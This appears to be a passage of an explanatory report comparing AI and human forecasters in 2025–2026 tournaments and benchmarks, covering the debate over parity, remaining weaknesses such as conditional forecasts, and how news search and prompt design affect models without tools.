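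De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer tournament still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points and the human forecaster Ben Shindel was second with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI and humans are equal.

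These were interim standings, and even a final ranking from 50 questions would depend heavily on luck. When Alexander compared the spring top ten with the summer standings in July, only two humans and two bots were in the top ten both times.

### The dispute over parity

In July, Alexander concluded that the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart, and guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and humans slightly better at everything else. By November, he believed that AI equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised systems (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

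The results are better evidence that AI forecasters equal the best humans than that they beat them. The professionals were slightly ahead in both 2026 FutureEval comparisons, and superforecasters led ForecastBench overall in July. But the margins were too small to show that either side was better, and the bots had improved rapidly.

De Neufville has also changed his mind. A year earlier, he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks judgement matters less than he assumed, because people often use it to avoid research that would take too long, while an AI can do the research. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents for one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. This kind of research keeps a forecaster's premises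 up to date, but few people would do it for a single question.

Good Judgment favours combining superforecasters with AI. It uses AI to write questions and reports but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients. It has not found language models to equal its superforecasters in this work, though it acknowledges the sample is small. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, just as Preseen has in AI forecasting, and it has not published the data. In July, it also cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments, but this was before Metaculus published the spring 2026 results, in which that lead almost vanished.

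Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey from early 2026 in which the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat ForecastBench's human score by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Many respondents doubted that this would mean much, because the benchmark has many questions about finance, sport and weather, for which data are plentiful. They expected AI to do worse on geopolitical questions with little data.

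A larger disagreement is about what happens after parity. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance decides so much of the outcome that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. Alexander generally disagrees with them but takes this argument seriously. Parity is consistent with both views, but if AI scores keep improving at the same rate and move clearly past those of the professionals, Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong. Alexander expects this to become clear within a year or two.

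Even a system that matches the best humans may make the same mistakes they do. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Alexander lists this among many cases where both human and AI forecasters underestimated AI progress.

Alexander also names conditional forecasts as a remaining weakness. About a year before his November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on questions such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. A forecast of France's chances "if still in the tournament" may be easier, because someone can look up whether the condition holds and the model does not have to work out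 what would cause it. The Institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasts, but in November the results were still months away.

### What the tournaments show about models without search

Almost all the AI systems that rival the best human forecasters can search for news, and many combine several models, so they are very different from a chatbot with search turned off.

Metaculus's own simple bots all use the same prompt of about 30 lines, usually with a summary of recent news, and combine five forecasts. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in April–June 2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus attributes the drop to other developers' systems, which now get much better forecasts from the models. In eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, the bot that reasoned more scored higher every time.

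For models without tools, the clearest figures come from ForecastBench. The Institute ran its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price in the prompt. According to Dominus, the typical score on the Brier Index was 51.5% without the price, barely above the 50% for an uninformed guess. With the price, the typical score was 68.1%, below the 70.9% for simply copying it. The best current model would probably do better, but 51.5% is far below the superforecasters' 75.6%, and the Institute plans to retire the leaderboard for models without tools.

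GPT-4.5 came close to superforecasters without search, scoring 0.101 in October 2025. Bastani and colleagues gave the models no access to news, but GPT-4.5's prompts included market prices and the recent values of data series, so it usually didn't need to know the current situation already.

In FutureEval, Metaculus also compared search setups using eleven bots. One bot did no research. Another ran the same model (DeepSeek-R1) with news from the service AskNews and scored higher, but not by enough to show that the news had helped. The lack of a clear benefit is surprising because the model had been released a year earlier.

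The prompt may be part of the reason. Metaculus's standard prompt includes today's date, background on the question, the exact rules for resolving it, and a statement that the resolution criteria have not yet been met. A model with this prompt cannot mistake the year or assume that the event is already over, even without news. Someone who types "Will the prime minister resign this year?" into a chatbot without search provides none of this information. No tournament has compared forecasts made that way with those of top humans.
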